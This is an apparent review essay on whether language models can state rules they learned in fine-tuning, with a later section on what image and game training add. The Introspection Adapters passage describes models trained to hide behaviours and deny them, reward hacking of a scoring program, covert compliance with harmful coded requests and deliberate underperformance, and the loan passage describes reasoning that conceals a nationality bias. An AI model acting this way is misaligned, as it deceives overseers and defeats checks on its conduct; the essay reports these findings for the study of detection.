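The lookup task is the most informative because the researchers knew which hidden step the model needed. They generated new tables for every example, so the model could not memorise the answers.

After each answer, the researchers asked the model to justify it. In a separate conversation, they asked it to explain the rules of every task except chess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the replies.

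Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the explanations did not improve with it in chess or Hot Square Capture, where the models invented rules. In one reply, a model said that a move's validity depended on whether the square between the two pieces was hot. The researchers conclude that the models could explain what they were doing only for sorting, and even there they sometimes claimed to be sorting alphabetically.

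A model that correctly explains how it sorted a list may not be reporting anything it learned. It can easily see the rule in the sorted list, and increasing order is also the obvious guess. The researchers ran into the problem of guessing in another version of the lookup task, in which the model had to add the two numbers. The model often stated the rule correctly after training, but it had guessed addition about as often before training.

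Hot Square Capture has a different weakness. The game has only 480 positions, so a model could learn a good move for each one without learning the rule about hot squares. In that case, it would have no such rule to report.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train both models on Hot Square Capture, this time letting them write out their reasoning before each move. They expected clear explanations to develop. Both models learned to play well, but their reasoning was often incoherent, and neither could state the rules afterwards. Llama had said before training that it did not know the game, but afterwards it gave false rules. Gpt-oss-20b still said it did not know the rules, even while choosing good moves. The training scored only the moves, so it did nothing to discourage false statements about the rules.

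The researchers list several reasons for caution. Their models learned the tasks very narrowly. For instance, a model that could sort a list was notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted one. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to write coherently about chess, even though the researchers mixed in ordinary instructions and answers to prevent this, so a bad explanation of a chess move may reflect a general loss of fluency. Both models are also far smaller than current frontier models.

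### Behaviour that models do report

Other fine-tuning experiments had more success. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, from January 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The training examples never described these choices as risk-taking, but the models used words like "bold" and "risk-taking" when asked to describe themselves.

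Owain Evans, the study's senior author, discussed its limits in the podcast episode *42 - Owain Evans on LLM Psychology* (Filan, 2025). A model trained only on its own risky choices also tended to describe the user's friend Alice as a risk-taker, although it had no information about her. When the training included cautious choices by Alice, the model distinguished its own behaviour from hers. The researchers also trained models to take risks only when the user's message began with a greeting. When asked whether their behaviour depended on some incidental feature of the prompt, these models were more likely to answer yes than models for which the greeting made no difference. Evans did not consider this a robust result, and said it was unclear whether any of the reports came from introspection.

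The result about Alice suggests that training simply makes the idea of risk more prominent in everything the model writes. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found evidence for something like this in open models. They replaced the fine-tuning with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal state. With the best version of the vector, models described themselves as expected in 100% of answers about risk and 87% of answers about insecure code, about the same as after fine-tuning.

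The vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated. When the researchers used one in place of the other, the share of expected answers was only 10–22%. This supports p.b.'s suggestion that fine-tuning merely switches on a signal the model could already put into words. It also makes the reports weaker evidence of self-knowledge. One test question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a signal that favours words about risk could produce the right answer without the model examining its own behaviour.

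That explanation doesn't work for reports that require a specific value. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled one. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average.

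Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 19 arithmetic functions with random six-letter names. Each example showed the result for a single input, such as 6 for an input of 19 when the function divides by three and rounds down. Although this training included no definitions of the functions, the model could then correctly define most of the simple ones. It had trouble with those that combined multiplication and addition.

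The model probably worked out these rules during training, not when it answered the question. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task. Even if it had memorised its training examples, it would have struggled to derive the rule from them while answering.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more detail. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

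score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes, put on a common scale, and w₁ to w₅ are the weights. The training data contained 50 choices for each character but none of the weights. The researchers used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

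The correlation between the stated and the learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-4o's statements therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights (0.54 squared). When the same models without this training stated weights, the correlations with the learned weights were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a flat explains very little of the result.

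### A loan officer that never mentions nationality

The loan experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* tested whether a model would mention its rule without being asked. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B, learned to favour Canadians over Americans within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, about 99.5% of its verdicts followed nationality.

Its reasoning hardly reflected this. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only in a summary of the application. In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old administrator spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model approved the loan when he was Canadian, writing that the shortfall was not a major concern, but rejected him when he was American, describing a high risk of default.

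A further test suggests that the written reasoning did affect the verdicts. The researchers took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the verdicts stayed the same. When they let the model add to the reasoning, 75% stayed the same, and when they kept only the first half of the reasoning, about 37% did.

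So nationality shaped the model's reasoning, which largely settled the verdict. The administrator's deficit played a part, but his nationality determined whether the model treated it as serious. One commenter argued that the model had in effect decided at the start and was using its text as a convenient record of the decision. Either way, a reader of the reasoning would not learn what distinguished the approved applicants from the rejected ones.

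The researchers also tried rules based on other attributes, including gender, occupation and education. The model learned nearly all of them, but mentioned them about as often as before training. The researchers point out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally, so it can't reward a model for citing nationality if the model never does.

The results for these other rules are less certain because it was difficult to judge whether a response really used an attribute as a reason. When the rule favoured applicants who spent more than they earned, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, counted any response that treated net income as important, even if the logic changed from one applicant to the next.

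The experiment also differs from *Tell Me About Yourself* in that it examined what the model wrote while judging applications, not how it would answer a direct question about its rule. A model that has learned to avoid discriminatory language may not mention nationality in its reasoning, even if it could name nationality as a factor when asked.

### What separates the successes from the failures

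A model may be able to report a rule if the rule is a familiar concept with a name, amounts to a personality trait, or is easy to guess. The table compares these three possible explanations with the results.

| What the model learned | Could it state this? | Familiar concept | Trait | Easy to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To choose risky options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| To sort numbers | Yes, unreliably | Yes | No | Yes |
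| To add 883 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How to weight five attributes | Roughly | Yes | Partly | No |
| A mixture of two unnamed functions | Poorly | Yes | No | No |
| To subtract before a lookup | Generally not | Yes | No | No |
| To capture from hot squares | No | No | No | No |
| To favour Canadians | Did not volunteer it | Yes | Yes | No |

Guessing can't explain all the successes, though it may well explain sorting. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by training GPT-3.5 to add or subtract random numbers of up to 1,000. The model still did well on functions like x + 883, which it had almost no chance of guessing. The weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment were also random, which rules out guessing there too.

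Models are better at stating rules that involve familiar concepts, since every rule that a model stated was familiar or had familiar parts. But familiarity isn't enough, because subtraction is as familiar as addition and both models certainly had a word for it. In the experiments on modal aphasia, Janus-Pro also had the word "triangle" and still could not use it to say what "leamasifer" meant.

The distinction between traits and procedures comes from a comment on *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*. A model trained to choose risky options can learn to do so by taking on a familiar kind of character, one that likes risk, and it can then describe that character. But no familiar kind of character looks at two Greek letters and subtracts their numbers, so a model trained to do this may learn the subtraction as a habit with no connection to how it describes itself.

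This fits risk-taking and the lookup task, but adding 883 is also a procedure, and GPT-3.5 could state it. There is also evidence that models report many of their traits badly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests. In one set, models had to predict how often, in each exam subject, they would abandon a correct answer when the user pushed back. Across all the tests, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04.

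Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but they did at least as well (0.28) when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general". Their answers therefore seem to have come from general knowledge about AI systems. On tests of harmful behaviour, the models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The two studies are compatible because they asked for different things. Betley and colleagues trained a single strong preference into their models and asked what it was. Blandfort and Pawar asked how a natural tendency varies from one situation to another, so a model could correctly report that it often gives in to pushback and still get a correlation of zero. They suggest that no single computation inside the model represents the rate of such a behavior, and that the rate exists only in how the weights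 respond across many conversations. If so, the model would have no internal value to base its report on.

None of the three explanations covers all the results, but in each success the question told the model what kind of answer to give. If a user asks what the function "rkadzu" computes, the model has a label to start from and only needs to supply a formula. In the experiment with Macbeth's flat, the question named the attributes, and the model supplied five numbers. The rules of Hot Square Capture are much harder to state because the model must also work out which features of the board matter.

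The mixture-of-functions experiment by Treutlein and colleagues supports this idea. They trained models on a mixture of two unnamed functions chosen from a set of five. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but when it had to identify the pair in a multiple-choice test, it did poorly, though better than the baseline.

These results are hard to compare because the successful studies mostly used larger models, and their training examples may have taught the rules less narrowly. A better test would be to train copies of one model on the lookup task with different hidden steps, such as adding, subtracting or taking the larger number. The researchers could then ask some copies to explain the rules and others what they do with the two numbers. If a copy named its own step more often than the other copies named that step, guessing could not explain the difference. If this happened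 only when copies were asked about the two numbers, the model would have had access to the step but needed help to find it.

### Training models to describe their own computation

Ordinary training rarely rewards a model for describing itself accurately, so several groups have tried training models to do this. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how changes to their internal states or prompts would affect their answers. In one task, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace part of its internal state with the matching part from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model must predict whether the answer changes and, if so, to what. In the other, the model answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and must predict how its answer would change without the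 hint.

The table shows how often different models predicted the result for Qwen3-8B exactly.

| Model making the prediction | Replaced internal state | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 54% | 58% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only about 9% of cases, but the researchers had chosen questions so that it would change in about half. Training largely corrected this underestimate. Qwen also learned to predict its own results better than Llama did, which suggests that it used something about itself that was not in the training examples.

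For the hints, Qwen's advantage over Llama may have a simple explanation. Qwen could answer the question as if the hint were absent and report the result, whereas Llama would make different mistakes if it tried this. Plunkett and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), in which models learned to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the next number they wrote would be even. A model can predict its answer this way without identifying what caused it. The objection is weaker for the replaced internal states, because the model would have to work out the effect of a change that never occurs in normal use.

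Plunkett and colleagues also trained their models to report weights. After training on the correct weights for half of the characters, the models' correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. For new characters, for whom the researchers had taught no preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Some of this improvement may come from learning how to use the scale from −100 to 100, but the models can't have memorised these weights.

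In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed to find hidden behaviour in models that someone else has fine-tuned. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that made all these versions describe what they had learned. A developer can attach the adapter to a new version of the same model and ask that version about its behaviour.

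The researchers tested the adapter on 56 models that had been trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny having them. An AI agent investigated each model and could make up to ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

The adapter was better at revealing what a model did than why. One test model had learned 52 habits, all of which exploited flaws in the program that scored its answers. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never reported their shared aim of getting high scores. Other models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. With the adapter, they often reported that they complied, but never mentioned the code.

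The adapter also produced false confessions. When the researchers applied it to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33% of the answers described such behavior, but so did about 16% of the answers from models that did not do this. An answer from the adapter is therefore a lead to investigate, not proof by itself.

The results are also relevant to whether the models in the forum study were simply too small. With an adapter, larger versions of Qwen3 were better at learning to report their behaviour. Those with 0.6 billion weights described 38% of their learned behaviours correctly, and those with 14 billion described 77%. Without an adapter, larger versions did no better than smaller ones, and the figure stayed below 10% at every size tested.

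This training also changes the model that the reports describe. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but their behaviour also shifted. Their answers therefore partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues reduce the problem of shifting behaviour by keeping the adapter separate, so that a developer can remove it after questioning the model.

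These methods ask a model about itself, whereas QUEEN and LLAMIA put a separate chess network's knowledge into words. Nobody seems to have tried these methods on chess yet. The forum post proposes training a model to explain its moves, with a judge that checks every claim about the board, and then testing whether the model also becomes better at describing itself in unrelated tasks. That test matters because accurate commentary may not reflect how the model chose its move.

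### How people compare

People also have knowledge that they can't put into words, and three findings from psychology resemble the results in models.

Optic aphasia, which the physician Carl Freund named in 1889, is a rare result of brain damage. Patients can't name objects they see, yet they can often mime how to use them. They can name the same objects when they touch them or hear a description. As with Arvenbrock's jersey, they have the knowledge but can't reach it by one particular route. However, the patients fail to name what they see, while a model with modal aphasia is given a name in text and fails to describe what it can draw. Before their injury, the patients could also name what they saw, whereas the model never learned the connection.

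Verbal overshadowing occurs when describing something makes people worse at recognising it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. In a later line-up, 38% of those who had described the face picked the right man, compared with 64% of the others. In 2014, a replication by many laboratories found a smaller difference of about 16 percentage points when the description came shortly before the line-up. Answering a question doesn't change a language model's weights, so it can't damage the model's memory in this way, but a bad description can mislead the model for the rest of the conversation.

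The closest parallel to the loan experiment is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with general ideas about what makes a good reason, and that an outside observer would suggest the same reasons. Blandfort and Pawar found much the same in models, whose answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general.

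People can sometimes report fairly accurately how they make choices. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which the weights people said they gave to different attributes correlated at about 0.80 with the weights behind their choices. The correlations for the trained models were similar, at 0.74 and 0.75, although the tasks were different.

The loan model differs from the shoppers because it wrote its reasons before giving a verdict, and changing those reasons often changed the verdict. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, so their explanation could not have affected it. Similar wording is also weak evidence of a similar process. Language models learn to give reasons from text that people wrote, so a model can produce a typical human excuse even if its internal process is unlike a person's.

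## Facts and general abilities: what does carry over

A model that cannot state the number on Arvenbrock's jersey may still have learned something from pictures that helps it with text. The evidence so far mostly concerns particular facts and descriptions of particular skills. General abilities, such as counting or planning ahead, carry over under different conditions.

An invented jersey number is arbitrary, so a model can learn it only from pictures of that jersey, and learning to draw the number does not necessarily help the model state it. An ability, by contrast, applies to many inputs, so thousands of examples push the weights towards the same computation. This may improve performance on any task that relies on that computation, even if the task shares no names or pictures with the training data.

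A model could therefore become very good at counting objects in pictures and still be unable to say how many objects an invented collection contains. It could also learn facts that carry over to text without improving its general abilities. Gemma 3 learned people's names from pictures and could then name many of them from descriptions, but that training would not have made it better at arithmetic.

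To measure the transfer of an ability, researchers compare two versions of a model on problems that are new to both:

transfer = score with the extra training − score without it

A positive result does not prove that the model learned a new ability, because the training may only have helped it use one it already had.

### What each kind of data adds

Meta's *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested the effect of removing single concepts such as yellow, and also measured how training on one kind of data affects what a model learns from another. The researchers trained models with 2.3 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of one kind of data, then repeated the training with up to 200 billion tokens of another kind mixed in. The three kinds were web text, photographs for the model to caption, and images for it to generate. Before testing how well a model understood images, they fine-tuned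 it on questions about images.

| Data added | Language | Image understanding | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | – | Better on every group of tests | Better |
| Image understanding | Slightly worse | – | Better |
| Image generation | Roughly unchanged | Roughly unchanged | – |

Text helped most with questions that required world knowledge or reading words and charts in an image. It even improved images the model generated without a caption. The researchers attribute the slight loss in language to the captions, which differ greatly from ordinary web text. They found the same pattern with three other ways of presenting images to the model.

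It is tempting to conclude that text teaches a model about the world and that this knowledge then improves its pictures. Another of their experiments suggests a less interesting explanation for part of the gain. They trained models on equal amounts of text and images, and varied how complicated the images were. They measured language by perplexity, which comes from the training penalty described earlier:

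perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

| Images in the training | Change in perplexity compared with text alone |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

The changes are small, around 1% or less, but plain backgrounds, which contain no information about language, surprisingly helped more than photographs did. Similarly, nonsense text in which each word repeats a single letter improved image generation more than real web text did. Some of the benefit of mixed training must therefore come from how it affects learning in general, rather than from knowledge that passes between modalities.

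The benefit also depended on which weights the two kinds of data shared. With plain backgrounds, sharing all the weights made language worse by 0.272. The improvement of 0.211 appeared when text and images shared attention, the part of each layer that lets tokens use information from one another, but had separate weights for processing each token afterwards. When they shared no weights, the effect disappeared.

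These experiments measured averages over broad tests, so they do not contradict the jersey results. A model could learn to draw thousands of numbers that it cannot state, with no visible change in its language scores.

### Joint training from the start

The Meta researchers recommend training on text and images together from the beginning. In one experiment, they trained every model on 1 trillion tokens, but for some models the first 200 to 800 billion were text only. The later images were added, the worse the model did on nearly all the visual tasks, while its language scores improved only a little.

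That comparison makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Images made up half of the data once they were added, so a model that had them from the start received 500 billion tokens of visual data, while one that waited for 800 billion tokens received only 100 billion.

This difference nearly disappeared in a larger experiment, in which the researchers trained models with 13.5 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. One model received images throughout training, and another received the same total amount of visual data in the last 40%. Joint training still did better, but only by about a point: 52.9% against 51.8% on language, and 41.4% against 40.7% on questions about images. The two models scored almost the same on image generation.

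The researchers also tried teaching language, image understanding and image generation one after another, in all six possible orders. None of the orders matched joint training on visual tasks, even when the researchers kept mixing in a little of the earlier training data.

Their explanation is "vision laziness". A model that is already good at text can often guess what an image shows from the surrounding words, so training does less to develop its visual processing. To test this, they gave models different amounts of text-only training, followed by the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. After more text-only training, the layers reserved for images were less active and the models attended less to image tokens. This fits the explanation, although lower activity does not by itself prove that a layer contributes less.

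Since image generation did little for the other abilities, the researchers also tried cutting it from 25% of the training data to 5% and adding text in its place. The language score rose from 52.9% to 54.3%, and the image understanding score rose from 41.4% to 43.1%. The model also followed captions slightly better when generating images, despite training on a fifth as much image-generation data.

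### Othello with pictures of the board

A board game is a simpler way to test what images add. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a model called VisOthello on both the moves of real games and pictures of the board before each move. They compared it with BERT, a language model that received only the moves, and ResNet-18, an image model that received only the current board.

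The table shows how often each model predicted a legal move and how often it predicted the move the player made. All three models started from random weights.

| Model | Legal, 1,000 games | Legal, 20,000 games | Player's move, 1,000 games | Player's move, 20,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (moves) | 89.5% | 92.9% | 20.5% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18 (picture) | 62.4% | 87.2% | 10.9% | 21.3% |
| VisOthello (both) | 91.3% | 93.8% | 27.2% | 36.7% |

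Chen and colleagues conclude that a model given pictures needs fewer games to learn, but their set-up gives VisOthello a large advantage. Its image encoder had already trained on all 20,000 games to predict the next move, even when the rest of VisOthello trained on only 1,000. With an encoder that had never trained on Othello, the share of VisOthello's moves that were legal fell from 94.0% to 92.0%, no better than BERT achieved without pictures.

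The advantage in predicting players' moves was also fragile. It had disappeared by 10,000 games, and BERT was ahead at 20,000. When both models started from publicly available weights instead of random ones, they were already level at 26.1% after 1,000 games.

The pictures did not make the model more robust either. When the researchers rotated the board by 180 degrees, which does not change the rules, the image model's share of legal moves fell to 28–35%. VisOthello stayed at 91–93% and BERT at 90–93%, so the record of moves probably accounts for this stability.

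VisOthello also received pictures during the test, so its results show that a model can combine a picture with a move list, but not that training on pictures improves play from the move list alone. Testing the trained model without pictures would show whether it does.

### From simple games to mathematics

There is more evidence that abilities carry over from games. Games suit reinforcement learning because, as *Stratagem* (2026) points out, a win, loss or draw gives a clear reward without anyone having to mark the answers.

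In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on two games. In a two-player version of Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The training included no mathematics problems.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. They then gave each model eight tests, mostly in mathematics but also in science and general knowledge.

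Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained OLMo3-7B on four kinds of logic puzzle, first to imitate a stronger reasoning model's solutions and then with reinforcement learning. They scored the model by the share of 100 hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Study | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
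| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| | | Geometry | 44.8% | 57.1% |
| | | Arithmetic about pictured blocks | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Eight reasoning tests | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | Same | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Same | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Same | 60.4% | 61.8% |
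| Maniparambil and colleagues | OLMo3-7B | Hard mathematics, 32 attempts | 16% | 36% |

The gains vary by task and by model. Snake and Rotation together added only three points on mathematics but 27 on block problems, which involve counting and simple sums. In SPIRAL, models gained about ten points if they had not yet learned to follow instructions or reason, and two or less if they had.

None of this requires the games to have taught the models any mathematical facts. Maniparambil and colleagues chose OLMo3-7B partly because it already knew mathematics from earlier training. They attribute the model's improvement to better searching and checking rather than to new mathematical content.

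### Better reasoning or longer, neater answers

The main objection is that the game itself may not matter. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing out its reasoning and giving its answer in the right format, and practice at this might raise its scores on many tests, whatever the subject.

Xie and colleagues ran several versions of the Snake training that help test this. In one, they replaced the correct moves with random ones, so the model still earned points for layout but learned nothing about good play.

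| Snake training | Mathematics | Block arithmetic | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 54.9% | 44.8% |
| Full version | 49.4% | 82.6% | 55.0% |
| Random answers marked correct | 47.5% | 55.4% | 47.5% |
| No advice in the prompt on how to reason | 48.0% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| Game described in text, without pictures | 48.5% | 80.1% | 50.3% |
| Imitating answers instead of reinforcement learning | 38.0% | 71.5% | 32.1% |

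Random answers produced almost no gain, so practice with the layout is not enough without useful feedback. This control does not show whether the feedback has to come from a game, or whether it works by encouraging longer reasoning. Answers grew longer during training with the full version, and none of the controls held length constant.

The version without pictures is the clearest case of an ability carrying over from text to images. Playing Snake from written descriptions alone improved the model's answers about pictures nearly as much as playing with both descriptions and pictures. Those descriptions contain no facts about the blocks in the test images, so the gain must come from something more general.

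That general benefit may not be specific to Snake. Other researchers had trained the same Qwen model on mathematics to produce MM-Eureka, which scored 79.3% on the block problems, close to the 82.6% the model scored after training on Snake. So training without the game also produced most of the largest gain in the study.

MM-Eureka scored only 3.8% on one geometry test, where the original model scored 45.6%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have removed that much skill in geometry, so the marking scheme probably didn't accept the form of MM-Eureka's answers. This one score accounts for most of the 28.7-point lead in geometry that Xie and colleagues report for training on games over training on mathematics.

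SPIRAL provides some evidence that longer responses don't fully explain the improvement. In one comparison, the model's responses stayed between about 1,300 and 1,500 characters while its score on reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%. When Liu and colleagues left out a correction that stabilises the training, the model almost stopped writing its reasoning and its score fell from 44% to 40%, so writing some reasoning seems to be necessary.

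However, the comparison between models suggests that much of the improvement in models without earlier reasoning training came from habits that ordinary training would also have taught. Models that already had such training gained little, but they should have benefited substantially if games taught a new form of reasoning. The results of simple imitation also support this, since copying 25,000 games by a stronger model gave Qwen3-4B-Base 5.7 points of its 10.5-point gain.

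Imitation does not always help. Models trained to copy Snake answers got worse at mathematics and geometry, possibly because imitation changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models after both kinds of training and found that those trained by reinforcement learning behaved more like the original model.

Liu and colleagues looked for specific habits that models carried from games into mathematics. Another language model judged that 72% of game responses late in training and 71% of mathematics solutions worked through separate cases. Calculating expected values, which is useful in poker, appeared in 78% of game responses but only 28% of solutions. Finding similar habits in both places suggests, but does not show, that the habits caused the higher scores.

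In the puzzle study, the original model hardly reasoned on the hard problems: its solutions contained about three identifiable steps, compared with about 20 after it had imitated the stronger model. Imitation alone raised its score from 16% to 23%, which fits the objection well. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the score to 29% and lengthened the runs of calculating and checking, but made the model less likely to try an idea and abandon it. Adding a reward for unusual correct solutions partly reversed that decline and raised the score to 36%. The runs of calculation also became shorter, so more calculation cannot explain this last gain. With only 100 problems, though, the seven-point gain could partly be luck.

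In September 2026, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *GlyphBench*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, on mathematics, or on code. The copies then answered the same computer-generated problems from Reasoning Gym, with the same output limits. The game-trained copy scored 63.48%, higher than the other two copies and the original model.

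All three copies had practised reasoning towards answers that a program could check, so that practice alone does not explain the game-trained copy's lead. But Reasoning Gym includes logic puzzles and games, so it favours that copy more than an ordinary mathematics exam would. The choice of training problems may also have mattered. To isolate the effect of the game, researchers could train one copy on Snake and another on an unrelated task with equally reliable feedback, match the length of their answers, and test both on mathematics.

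Creus Castanyer and colleagues also found that a model's ability to plan depends heavily on how a game is presented. In the survival game Craftax, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when given a grid of symbols, 3.7% with pictures and 0.3% with the game's own text description. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the gap between the two text versions is large.

### What images add to text-only knowledge

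Training on images could also teach a model things about colour, size and space that help when no image is present. Before 2025, the evidence for any effect on text was mixed. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) review that evidence in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They cite a gain of about eight points on language tests for a model called FLAVA but losses for other models, and conclude that harm was more common.

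Qin and colleagues then compared each of seven vision-language models with the language model it was built from. They described scenes in text and asked questions that depended on facts about categories, such as that a dog is an animal. Six of the seven vision-language models did better than the originals. But when they asked about such facts directly, for example whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. Training on images had apparently helped the models use the information they already had about categories without adding much to it.

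*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) reports that vision-language models scored modestly higher than the language models they were built from on a test of spatial relations that describes scenes only in words. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 45.5%, compared with 42.6% for its language model, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1%, compared with 37.9%. Training on images may have caused these gains, but developers make other changes when they build a vision-language model, and additional text or fine-tuning could produce gains of this size.

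Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, found no such benefit on a stricter test. They gave models a short program that draws the lines of rectangles and trapeziums in shuffled order, and asked how many of each shape it would draw. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better when they saw the finished picture. They did no better than their text-only counterparts when given only the program, and their internal states contained no more information about the shapes than their counterparts' did.

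The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL to respond to the program with the internal state it would have had if shown the picture. This improved its counting from text, even for drawings more complicated than those in the training, although the training never included the counts. The model could therefore learn to use its visual processing for text, but its usual training with images had not taught it to.

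Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, took a different approach and tested what models rely on. They averaged a model's representations of text and of images and took the difference as a direction, v, scaled to length 1. While the model answered questions in text, they removed that direction from its internal state, h:

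new h = h − (h · v)v

Removing this direction from Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following directions but raised it by 5.6 points on a logic task. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. In LLaMA-7B, a similar model without image training, removing the direction lowered accuracy on the first task by only two points.

This is good evidence that Chameleon uses something connected with images when it reasons about space in text. It does not show that Chameleon reasons better as a result, because a model can come to depend on a new method for something it could already do. The effect also varied between models. Some text-only Qwen models already relied on a similar direction, which image training then strengthened. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing that direction left performance on the directions task almost unchanged but harmed performance on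 a task about coloured objects.

Image training can also lose spatial information. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how much of the information in a caption's words survives in CLIP. For single-sentence captions, CLIP kept 98% of the signal about colour but only 52% of the signal about spatial relations, and a wider text encoder did not help. CLIP may lose spatial relations because it is trained to match captions with images, and few of its training captions differ only in the way that "a cup on a book" differs from "a book on a cup".

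CLIP's result for colour shows that it preserves what a caption states, but doesn't show that it learned the usual colours of things from images. None of these recent comparisons tests whether a model trained on images is better at saying, from text alone, what colour an unfamiliar fruit is or which of two animals is larger. Books and websites already describe many such facts, so a fair test would need objects whose colour or size appears in pictures but not in the training text. It would again test knowledge of particular facts, like Arvenbrock's number.
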